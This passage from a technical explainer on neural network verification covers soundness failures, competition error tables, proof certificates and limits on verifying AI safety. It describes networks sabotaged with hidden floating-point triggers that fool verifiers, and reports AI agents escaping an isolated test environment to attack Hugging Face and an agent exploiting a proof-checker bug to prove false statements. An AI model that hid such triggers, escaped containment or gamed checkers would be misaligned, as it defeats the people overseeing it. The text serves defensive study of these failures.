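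- **It uses a different distance.** The distance here is the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If each of 784 pixels changes by 0.1, the length is 2.8, far beyond 0.61. An equal change to every pixel is covered only up to about 0.022.
- **The confidence applies to each guarantee separately.** A developer who issues 10,000 guarantees with 99.9% confidence should expect up to ten of them to rest on an unlucky sample.

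If the labels of the noisy versions are too mixed to show that p is more than 1/2, the method gives no guarantee. The smoothed copy may still be robust at that image, and more samples could show this. The original network may be robust there too.

The table shows what each answer tells us about a robustness property, provided that the program itself calculates correctly.

| Method | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |
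|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | The property holds for every valid input. | Some valid input breaks it. | The program ran out of time or memory, and the property may hold or fail. |
| Interval or linear bounds | The property holds for every valid input. | The bounds alone never give this answer. | The bounds were too loose, and the property may hold or fail. |
| Tolerance δ | The property holds, and every output is more than δ away from the forbidden region. | Some output is at most 2δ away from the forbidden region, but the property may still hold. | The program ran out of time or memory. |
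| Random tests | With the stated confidence, the property fails on less than the stated share of inputs from the tested distribution. | The property fails, and the failed test is a counterexample. | There were too few tests to support the stated share. |
| Randomized smoothing | With the stated confidence, the smoothed copy keeps its label within the stated distance. | The method never gives this answer. | The sample was too mixed or too small, which settles nothing about either classifier. |

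## Checking whether a real verifier is sound

The guarantees in the last section assume that the verifier calculates correctly. A soundness proof, however, concerns an algorithm that works on a network with exact arithmetic. In practice we have a program that is meant to implement the algorithm, and a network that other software will run later. Such a program can return a wrong "yes" for three reasons:

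- **Bugs.** The program does something other than what the algorithm prescribes.
- **Rounding inside the verifier.** The program follows the algorithm, but its numbers have limited precision, so a bound that should be slightly above 1 comes out as 1.
- **A different network.** The verdict is right for the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers and gives other outputs.

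In the first two cases, the program proves something false about the mathematical network. In the third, it proves something true, but not about the network people use. More careful arithmetic in the verifier therefore removes the second problem but not the third.

### Bugs

A verifier can give a wrong answer because it misreads the query. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's older query language had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in small ways. Suppose a parser misread the "or" in a query about a ten-class classifier as an "and". The verifier would then look for an input on which all nine wrong classes beat the right one, find none, and report that the classifier is robust. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers, which makes such mistakes less likely.

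Some bugs don't affect a verifier's proofs. For example, the developer of Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, found that a last-minute bug had corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. Other bugs affect the bounds a verifier computes. The tool ACT tests for these by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within its computed bounds. A result outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but the test can miss errors because it only tries some of the possible inputs.

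### Rounding inside the verifier

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to 2^25. The sum 1 + 2^24 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2^24. So the calculation

(1 + 2^24) − 2^24

gives 0. If we reorder it as 1 + (2^24 − 2^24), it gives 1, which is the exact answer. With 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant digits, both orders give 1, but the same thing happens with 2^53 in place of 2^24.

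Rounding can produce a false proof. Adding a bias of 2^−24, about 0.00000006, to the max network's output raises its largest output on the square to slightly above 1, so the property "the output never exceeds 1" is false. But 1 + 2^−24 rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a verifier that rounds in the usual way gets an upper bound of 1 and reports a proof. A careful verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so its upper bound is the next representable number above 1 and it reports no proof.

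Bound propagation makes this easy, since the verifier only has to round each step outwards. Verifiers that call general optimisation software are harder to protect, because the software may accept solutions that are only approximately right. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits such errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that this network fooled three of the eight verifiers tested (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly). A fourth crashed with an error in its optimiser, and the other four were not fooled.

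A promise of sound rounding may cover only some hardware. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can use GPUs to handle large networks, but its developers promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

### The network that people run

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's exact-arithmetic output. It is *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. The deployed output depends on numerical precision and on the order of additions, which may change between runs on parallel hardware.

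Suppose a verifier calculates 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds outwards. If it works from left to right, it gets the range from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2 and then the range from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. If it does the subtraction first, it gets exactly 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic, but a deployed network that adds from left to right outputs 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the verifier uses the deployed network's precision, rounding rule and order of operations, and that it can fail otherwise.

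They then built networks that exploit the difference. Each contains a unit that adds up constants, and the result depends on how the computer adds them. One result leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and another switches on a hidden part that makes it misclassify almost everything. They hid these triggers in a handwritten-digit classifier, whose accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11% when a trigger fires.

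One trigger is the sum above, which detects whether the network runs with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The other three detect the order of the additions. The hardest of these adds 512 ones, then a large number ω such as 2^24, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the trigger. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 512 and misses the possible result of 0.

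| Trigger | When it fired | Verifiers fooled (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the precision it was built to detect | 8 |
| Order, easy | in 5 of 8 environments | 0 |
| Order, harder | in 1 of 8 environments | 4 (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN) |
| Order, hardest | in none of 8 environments | 8 |

The eight environments combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network with the easy trigger classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when given them one at a time, and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

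The precision result is the clearest failure, since the verifiers certified networks that misclassify almost everything when run at the other precision. The hardest order trigger never fired in the experiments, so the behaviour the verifiers missed there was possible but unobserved. Szász and colleagues still consider this a failure, because nobody can list all the orders a complex system might use. They attribute the successes on the harder order trigger to luck, as the verifiers' wider bounds or different order happened to cover the bad output.

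These networks are sabotaged, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain a unit that adds and subtracts 2^24. The results matter most to someone verifying a network that an untrusted supplier trained.

#### What practical soundness would cost

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness, but their evidence is weaker than that claim. They prove that some obvious orders of addition, such as largest numbers first, don't always give the smallest possible result. They hypothesise that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, and note that a similar problem is NP-hard.

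Even if the hypothesis is true, a verifier needs only a bound that covers all orders, not the exact worst order. Numerical analysis provides a simple one. If we add n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic in any order, and no intermediate result is too large for the format, the rounding error is at most (n − 1) · 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006. For 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, it is about 4, so a verifier that used this bound would include both 0 and 1 among the possible results and would not certify the sabotaged network. However, these bounds are looser and grow from layer to layer, so the verifier would answer "don't know" more often.

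Suppose a verifier uses the tolerance δ from the last section and proves that every exact output is more than δ away from the forbidden region. If we can also show that rounding changes the output by less than δ, the deployed network is safe too. Without this margin, rounding could move an output into the forbidden region.

### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to apply tools for ordinary software, which handle floating-point numbers directly, to the code that computes the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works.

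One of their examples is the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. For x = 15, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375. The third representable number after 15 is about 15.00000286. Adding 1 should give 16.00000286, but representable numbers are further apart above 16, so the sum rounds up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large, and the result falls to about 0.93749994. A verifier for the mathematical network would correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the proof would not apply to the program.

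Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each, either because they had built it in or because they had tried every input. On average, eight software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest, so about one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh barely helped.

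Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of these test programs. But software verifiers are still far behind the specialised verifiers in scale, and even a correct verdict applies only to one program with a particular mathematical library. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify enough of these implementation details for verification at this level.

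Integer arithmetic is easier to handle. As long as no sum overflows, integers add up to the same total in any order, so the verifiers for quantized networks described earlier can model the deployed calculation exactly.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The yearly competition is the largest public test of verifiers. Because a wrong answer loses 150 points, answering raises a tool's expected score only if its answer has more than about a 94% chance of being right. But the organisers count a negative total on a benchmark as 0, so once a tool's total is that low, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score. NeuralSAT had −3,270 points on the sentence classifiers and still came fourth overall.

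The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample. If it does, the other tool's proof was false. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points.

Counterexamples near a boundary need a special rule, because the tool and the organisers' software may round differently. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changed the question, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime and distinguished three results:

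- If the output satisfies the query exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output misses the query by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.
- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

Under the second case, a tool can get full points for a wrong answer about the max network. The network's largest output on the square is exactly 1, so the property "never exceeds 1" is true. A tool that returned (1, 0) as a counterexample would still get full points, as would a tool that proved the property. If we add the bias of 2^−24, the property becomes false, but the reference software, running in 32-bit arithmetic, would still output 1 for (1, 0), so both answers would again get full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no fixed reference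 calculation can settle such borderline cases for every implementation.

The report on the competition lists the following errors in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
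| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 | |

The column counts missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples on any benchmark, which fits the bug that its developer described, so we can infer little about its proofs from its total. α,β-CROWN's single error is probably also a missing or invalid counterexample. The results list no settled answer for that instance, so no other tool had a valid counterexample that could have refuted a proof.

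A low error count is not evidence of soundness either. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports that a property holds if these stay within the limits. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the organisers credited it with 204 correct verdicts that a property holds, and it had only two errors. On the image generators, they credited it with nine such verdicts, one more than any other tool.

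### Tests with known answers

We can detect more false proofs if we know the right answers in advance. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark contains networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, using the encoding from an earlier section. The safety property is false for the fifty formulas that have a solution and true for the fifty that do not.

Only the false properties can reveal that a verifier is unsound. The true properties test whether it can find proofs and whether it reports false counterexamples. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties, so they passed the soundness test without reporting any proofs.

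Passing also does not rule out rare errors. As with the random tests in the last section, from 50 correct answers we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%, and only for networks with one hidden layer that encode random formulas. The test would not detect a bug in the code for convolutions or sigmoid units.

Eight tools found all 50 counterexamples in SAT ReLU, so these are also fairly easy to find. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard search methods to find. This matters because an unsound verifier often searches for a counterexample first and reports a proof if the search fails. The benchmark has 60 instances on two networks, a simple one and one with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45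 instances and Vibecheck for 39. CORA found none but made no errors, because it gave no answer on those instances. NeuralSAT made eight errors.

ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, so its 200 vision transformer proofs come from a verifier that the benchmark has not tested. The organisers did not score any tool against the known answers in 2026, but they are considering doing so in future competitions.

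### Proofs that a small program can check

We can have a verifier produce a proof and check it with a separate program, so that we don't have to trust the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible, because such a verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms. A proof checker can be much smaller, and if it is correct, bugs in the verifier can't make it accept an invalid proof.

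A counterexample is already easy to check, since we only need to run the network on it. To certify that none exists, the verifier returns a tree of cases with a contradiction for each. For the max network, let u be the value of the first unit. On the square, the other two units always equal x2 and 0, so the output is y = u + x2. Suppose that y > 1. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases:

| Case | Constraints | Their sum |
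|---|---|---|
| First unit active | 1 < y, y = u + x2, u = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 | 1 < 1 |
| First unit inactive | 1 < y, y = u + x2, u = 0, x2 ≤ 1 | 1 < 1 |

The checker adds up the left and right sides and confirms that the variables cancel. It must also confirm that the two cases cover every input and that y = u + x2 follows from the network and the square. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each constraint, as in the Farkas lemma from an earlier section. Here all the multipliers are 1. The check does not depend on how the verifier found them.

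Rounding can make a certificate fail its check. If the right multiplier is 1/3 and the verifier stores 0.3333333, the variables may not cancel. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which added such proofs to the verifier Marabou, explains that the check then fails and the user receives a warning, so the user is left without a proof rather than with a false one. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions. The time to check a case then grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

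#### The size of the proof

Each case can have a short certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that if linear constraints on d variables contradict each other, some d + 1 or fewer of them are enough to show it. The cases in the table have four variables, x1, x2, u and y, so the limit is five constraints, and each case uses four.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, and this is probably unavoidable. If every true robustness property of a ReLU network had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

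Two papers address the size of proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. This substantially shortened the proofs on several benchmarks and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, not counting the time needed to produce the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the network with a simplified one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The proof has two parts, one showing that the simplified network's outputs include the original's and one showing that the simplified network has the property. The method looks for a proof only after a verifier has reported that the property holds, and any verifier can be used for this.

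#### What we still have to trust

The checker may also have bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. This checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could make the same kind of mistakes as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a new version in Imandra, a programming language that also lets users prove theorems about their programs. The proofs cover both the checker and the mathematics behind it, including the use of the Farkas lemma. We then have to trust Imandra, a general tool that other people also use and test.

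The checker also has to start from the right network and property. If it takes its constraints from the verifier's parser, a parsing error affects both programs, and a valid certificate will prove a statement about the wrong network or property.

Certificates of this kind prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic. As far as we trust the checker, they remove the first two causes of wrong answers but not the third. One of the sabotaged digit classifiers could have a valid certificate, because it is robust in exact arithmetic.

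The 2026 competition did not require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have no certificates yet.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" network

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The table applies the main questions to this result, one of the best supported in the field.

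| Question | Answer for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|
| Which network and which property did the verifier check? | The competition's 45 network files and ten properties from 2017. A developer who retrains or compresses a network needs a new proof. |
| What does "holds" mean for this tool? | For α,β-CROWN, a proof that covers every valid input. SobolBox also reported that 115 of the properties hold, but it had only searched for violations. |
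| Which arithmetic does the verdict cover? | Exact arithmetic, not the code that an aircraft would run. |
| How much room is there before the property fails? | The verdict doesn't show this. A proof with a stricter limit would. |
| Who tried to refute it? | Thirteen tools ran on this benchmark, and none found a valid counterexample to any of the 139 properties. Five proved them all, and they use several different methods, so a shared error is less likely. |
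| How does the tool do when the answers are known? | α,β-CROWN was right on all 100 SAT ReLU instances and had one error on SoundnessBench. |
| Can someone else check the proof? | The competition did not ask for certificates, so an outsider would have to run a verifier again. |

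## What the definition shows about general AI systems

The impossibility theorems described so far concern particular kinds of network. Several authors conclude much more broadly that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI at all. Their theorems, like Sälzer and Lange's, concern infinite sets of cases, so whether a theorem applies to a particular system depends on what the theorem's set contains.

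### Rice's theorem and arbitrary programs

The oldest of these arguments treats an AI system as a computer program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, not of its text. An algorithm can decide whether a program's text contains the word "print", for example, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7.

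The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe, and Q is some unsafe program. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P silently and then, if P stops, behaves like Q. The new program is unsafe exactly if P stops, so an algorithm that recognised all safe programs would solve the halting problem.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this construction, replacing Q with a routine that harms humans. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will do harm on that input. From this they concluded that nobody can build a perfect containment for a superintelligence.

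The proof needs only one program, because the simulated machine can be part of the program's input. Whether a fixed system does harm on a given input can therefore be undecidable. This can happen only if the system is unsafe, because if it does no harm on any input, the algorithm that always answers "harmless" is correct on every input. Whether the system as a whole is safe is a single question, so it cannot be undecidable, since undecidability applies only to infinite sets of questions.

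To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions are not enough, because an interpreter on a computer without a network connection can run any program, yet none of them can send an email. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from theorems of Kurt Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that is unpredictable in general can still be proven never to do one particular thing.

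Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that, at best, we have to accept a small error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true only if the method must classify every machine. A method that approves only machines with a proof of safety never approves a harmful one, though it rejects many harmless ones.

### Arguments from complexity and self-reference

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from a different theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million zeros.

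Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that no sound proof system can prove that a particular text has very high complexity. Suppose a sound system could prove, for some text, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. A short program could then go through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one with such a conclusion, and print that text. If this program is 10,000 bits long, its existence contradicts the proof.

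Hasan considers records that each contain one input, the system's output and a policy. He proves that no fixed proof system can prove statements of the form "this record complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds n" once n is large enough. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity.

A verifier can check that a record complies with a policy without proving anything about the record's complexity. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 30, and a record contains a million random digits of sensor data and the chosen speed, 25. A program can confirm that 25 is at most 30 and ignore the sensor data.

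The theorem also concerns single records, whereas one proof about a system can cover all its records at once. For example, the proof that the max network's output never exceeds 1 on the square covers even inputs with a million random digits. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But he already defines a verifier as a program that checks proofs in a fixed theory, so if his conclusion were right, attached proofs would not help either.

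*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an accurate and trusted AI system can't match humans at recognising programs that never enter a harmful state. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people may assume that it is accurate.

To see why, suppose a program passes its own code to the AI system and enters a harmful state if and only if the system declares the program safe. An accurate system never declares this program safe, because doing so would make the program unsafe. The program is therefore safe, and people who trust the system can work this out, but the system cannot declare it. The theorem depends on programs that can call their own verifier, so it gives no reason to doubt a proof about a system that can't.

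A safe system that can modify itself might become unsafe. For many rules of self-modification, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, meaning that safe programs stay safe and unsafe ones stay unsafe. This does not rule out predicting what happens to a program already known to be safe. For example, suppose the rule replaces every program with the same unsafe one. The programs that keep their status are then those that were unsafe to begin with, and no algorithm can decide which those are. But a program known to be safe will always become unsafe, so its outcome is predictable.

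If a safe program may replace itself with any program it can write, predicting the result is undecidable again. A designer can avoid this by allowing only replacements that come with a proof of safety.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle examines more closely what undecidability rules out. His gatekeeper judges programs written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory. The verdict must depend only on a program's visible behaviour. An earlier section discussed the rule never to perform a certain action. Pérez-Acle shows that two other common rules are worse:

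| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

To check the rule about secrets, the gatekeeper has to compare two runs of the program with different secrets. Reports that agree so far may still differ later, and if one report is shorter, that run may only be slower. For the rule about requests, an answer to one request is no evidence about the next, and an unanswered request may still be answered.

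Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule only if some finite record of the program's actions guarantees compliance, whatever the program does later. A rule such as "publish a signed statement before acting" meets this condition. He therefore advises rule writers to require a visible action, where possible, rather than the absence of one.

#### The safe programs that a rulebook omits

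Pérez-Acle also shows that a sound rulebook of n bits omits a safe program of about n bits. This program contains a copy of the rulebook and searches for evidence that the rulebook permits the program itself. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden action. A sound rulebook can't permit such a program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe.

He built these programs for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was only about 940 characters longer than its rulebook. The gatekeeper can add the omitted program as an exception, but the extended rulebook then omits another one.

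Even given this result, a rulebook can handle programs longer than itself. For example, the one-line rule "permit any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation" permits programs of any length.

#### A limit on running time

A limit on running time makes all three rules decidable (the rule about requests also needs a limit on their number). But no method that is always right can be much faster than running the program until the limit. For any method, there is a program that applies the method to its own text, performs the forbidden action if the method returns "safe", and otherwise does nothing. If the method finishes well before the limit, the program has time to make the method's answer wrong. The program can be short, since even a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits to write down.

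Pérez-Acle tested eight methods against the programs constructed to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that ran the program for the whole limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. So in the worst case, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. A faster check has to leave some programs undecided or make mistakes.

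#### Admission lists

A gatekeeper doesn't need to determine whether each program is compliant. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a gatekeeper must admit from the larger group it may admit, which contains every compliant program. The gatekeeper must admit everything in the first group and reject everything outside the second. It can do this and always reach a decision if and only if some decidable set contains the whole first group and nothing outside the second.

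Suppose an assistant only needs scripts that combine functions from an approved set, and none of these functions can perform the forbidden action. The gatekeeper can recognise such scripts from their text and refuse everything else. It will refuse many harmless programs, but the assistant doesn't need them. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, also admits only programs that it can prove safe. No approved set is sufficient if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program.

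A simple rule for approving machines can reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of certain small sizes and rejected any that contained the forbidden action. This rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

#### Random programs

The 2.2 million random programs in Pérez-Acle's simulations had 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% were unsafe. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then. The longest programs were the hardest to judge:

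| Steps | Unsafe programs with 24 instructions that the test permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

With 64 steps, the test missed two unsafe programs of any length, and with 128 or more it missed none.

For the rule about secrets, longer tests didn't remove all errors. From 64 steps onwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. After 4,096 steps, it still wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these publishes the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one report is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

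These programs were random sequences of instructions, so the percentages may not hold for programs that an AI agent writes to do a job. They are not evidence about programs that someone writes to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Proving that one system is safe

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge points out that an argument similar to Alfonseca and colleagues' would seem to make all programs unpredictable, even one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular programs and have proved that an entire operating system is correctly implemented. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that some programs can be predicted despite the halting problem.

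Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, also call it a misreading to think that undecidability prevents us from proving a particular program safe. They explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and rules out a violation.

For example, suppose a controller stores a number x, which starts at 0. At every step, it receives a sensor reading s between 0 and 1 and uses the max network to replace x with the larger of x and s. We want to prove that x never exceeds 1, however long the controller runs. The invariant is that x lies between 0 and 1, which holds at the start and implies that x does not exceed 1. It still holds after each step if the network's output is between 0 and 1 whenever x and s are both between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary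 robustness property that a verifier can prove.

One property of a three-unit network thus covers runs of any length, even though reachability is undecidable in general for networks that run on their own output. Some safe systems have no such proof, because any fixed theory leaves some true safety statements unproved. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system to have a proof, rather than looking for one after building it.

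Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. They propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined by operations that preserve those properties. Their simplest example is a filter in which a judge function checks each output of the model, and the system replaces any rejected output with a fixed, acceptable answer. Every output the system returns therefore passes the judge, whatever the model does.

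The filter examines one output at a time, but an agent calls the model repeatedly. Acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result, as when two payments are each below a limit but together exceed it. Melo and colleagues note that the guarantee then no longer covers the whole system. They propose limiting the number of steps so that the agent always stops.

They also claim that if a system always stops, its other properties become decidable, but this also requires a limit on the size of the input. For example, Sälzer and Lange's graph classifiers stop on every graph, but no algorithm can verify all of them.

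### Finitely many inputs

A language model that reads a limited number of symbols and computes with fixed-width numbers has only finitely many possible inputs. A program can therefore check them all, as Melo and colleagues point out for networks with inputs of fixed length. The claim that no verification algorithm exists is therefore false for such models, but the earlier results on transformers show that the amount of computation required is still an obstacle. Sälzer and colleagues describe exact verification of fixed-width transformers with arbitrary positional encodings as practically intractable.

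Pérez-Acle's argument about time limits gives a similar result for programs with limited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't performed the forbidden action after 2^m steps, it never will. But any method that correctly decides whether each such program ever performs the action needs roughly 2^m steps for some of them. The method also needs at least about m bits of memory, so it can't use much less memory than the programs it checks.

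A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, so an agent that can write to one has more than 10^2,400,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest restricting systems to around 2^80 possibilities, which a computer checking 10^18 states per second would get through in two weeks. However, 80 bits can store only ten characters of text.

These bounds hold for the worst case, so a particular large system may still have a short proof. The proof for the controller with the max network doesn't check the states one by one, and it would be no longer if x had a thousand digits. Kang and Kim argue that, in practice, defending a real computer is like defending one with infinitely many states, because testing can cover only a tiny part of its states. Covering the rest requires a proof.

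### Writing a specification of "harmless"

Sälzer and Lange's definition starts from a network and two specifications, which somebody must already have written. The impossibility arguments also assume that the property to be checked has already been specified. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the harmful routine is an explicit part of the programming language. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Melo and colleagues assume a judge function and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

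It is hard to write such a specification for a language model because its output is text, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. A nurse and a person planning an overdose might use the same words to ask for a drug's lethal dose. A specification that refers only to the text has to accept the answer in both cases or reject it in both. It could tell the cases apart only if the input included reliable information about the person asking.

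A developer could instead train a second network to classify text as harmful or not, and require that it never flag the first network's outputs. This requirement is precise and, for texts of limited length, verifiable in principle. But a proof would show only that the model's outputs pass the classifier. If the classifier misses harmful texts in a rare language, a model that produces them can still be proven to meet the requirement. If the classifier filters every output, the requirement holds automatically, so a proof about the model adds nothing.

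Requirements on actions are easier to write down. For instance, "Never transfer more than 100 dollars without approval" refers to events that the payment software can record. But a proof of such a requirement is about a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may be able to do things that the model leaves out.

Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI had agents carry out hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. The agents got out through the package registry, a component for downloading software, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but it had assumed that the registry could only fetch packages. The agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the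 agents would still have escaped.

### What better theorem provers change

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. This helps verification because, as with the certificates described earlier, a separate checker can reject wrong proofs, so a model's mistakes only waste time. Proofs that used to take experts years may therefore become practical.

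A better prover doesn't change which statements have proofs. Kang and Kim prove this for any system in which one program proposes candidates and another checks them. If the system always gives up after some computable number of attempts and then reports that no proof exists, it is wrong about infinitely many provable statements, however good its proposals are. Likewise, a search for attacks will miss the attacks on infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever rule determines when it stops. A better prover also can't shorten a proof that has to be exponentially long, as some proofs about ReLU networks probably do.

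Strong provers also make errors in the proof checker matter more, since a search for anything that the checker accepts may find an error in the checker instead of a valid proof. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several such errors that AI systems had helped to find. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to prove a false statement in two different ways.

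Writing a correct specification remains a bottleneck even for ordinary software. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real problems in existing programs. They solved 85.0% without a formal specification and between 94.0% and 96.2% with a correct one, depending on the proof tool. Part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but agents with a correct specification still solved 6.9 percentage points more on average than agents given only that information. Agents that had to write the specification themselves did no better than agents without one.

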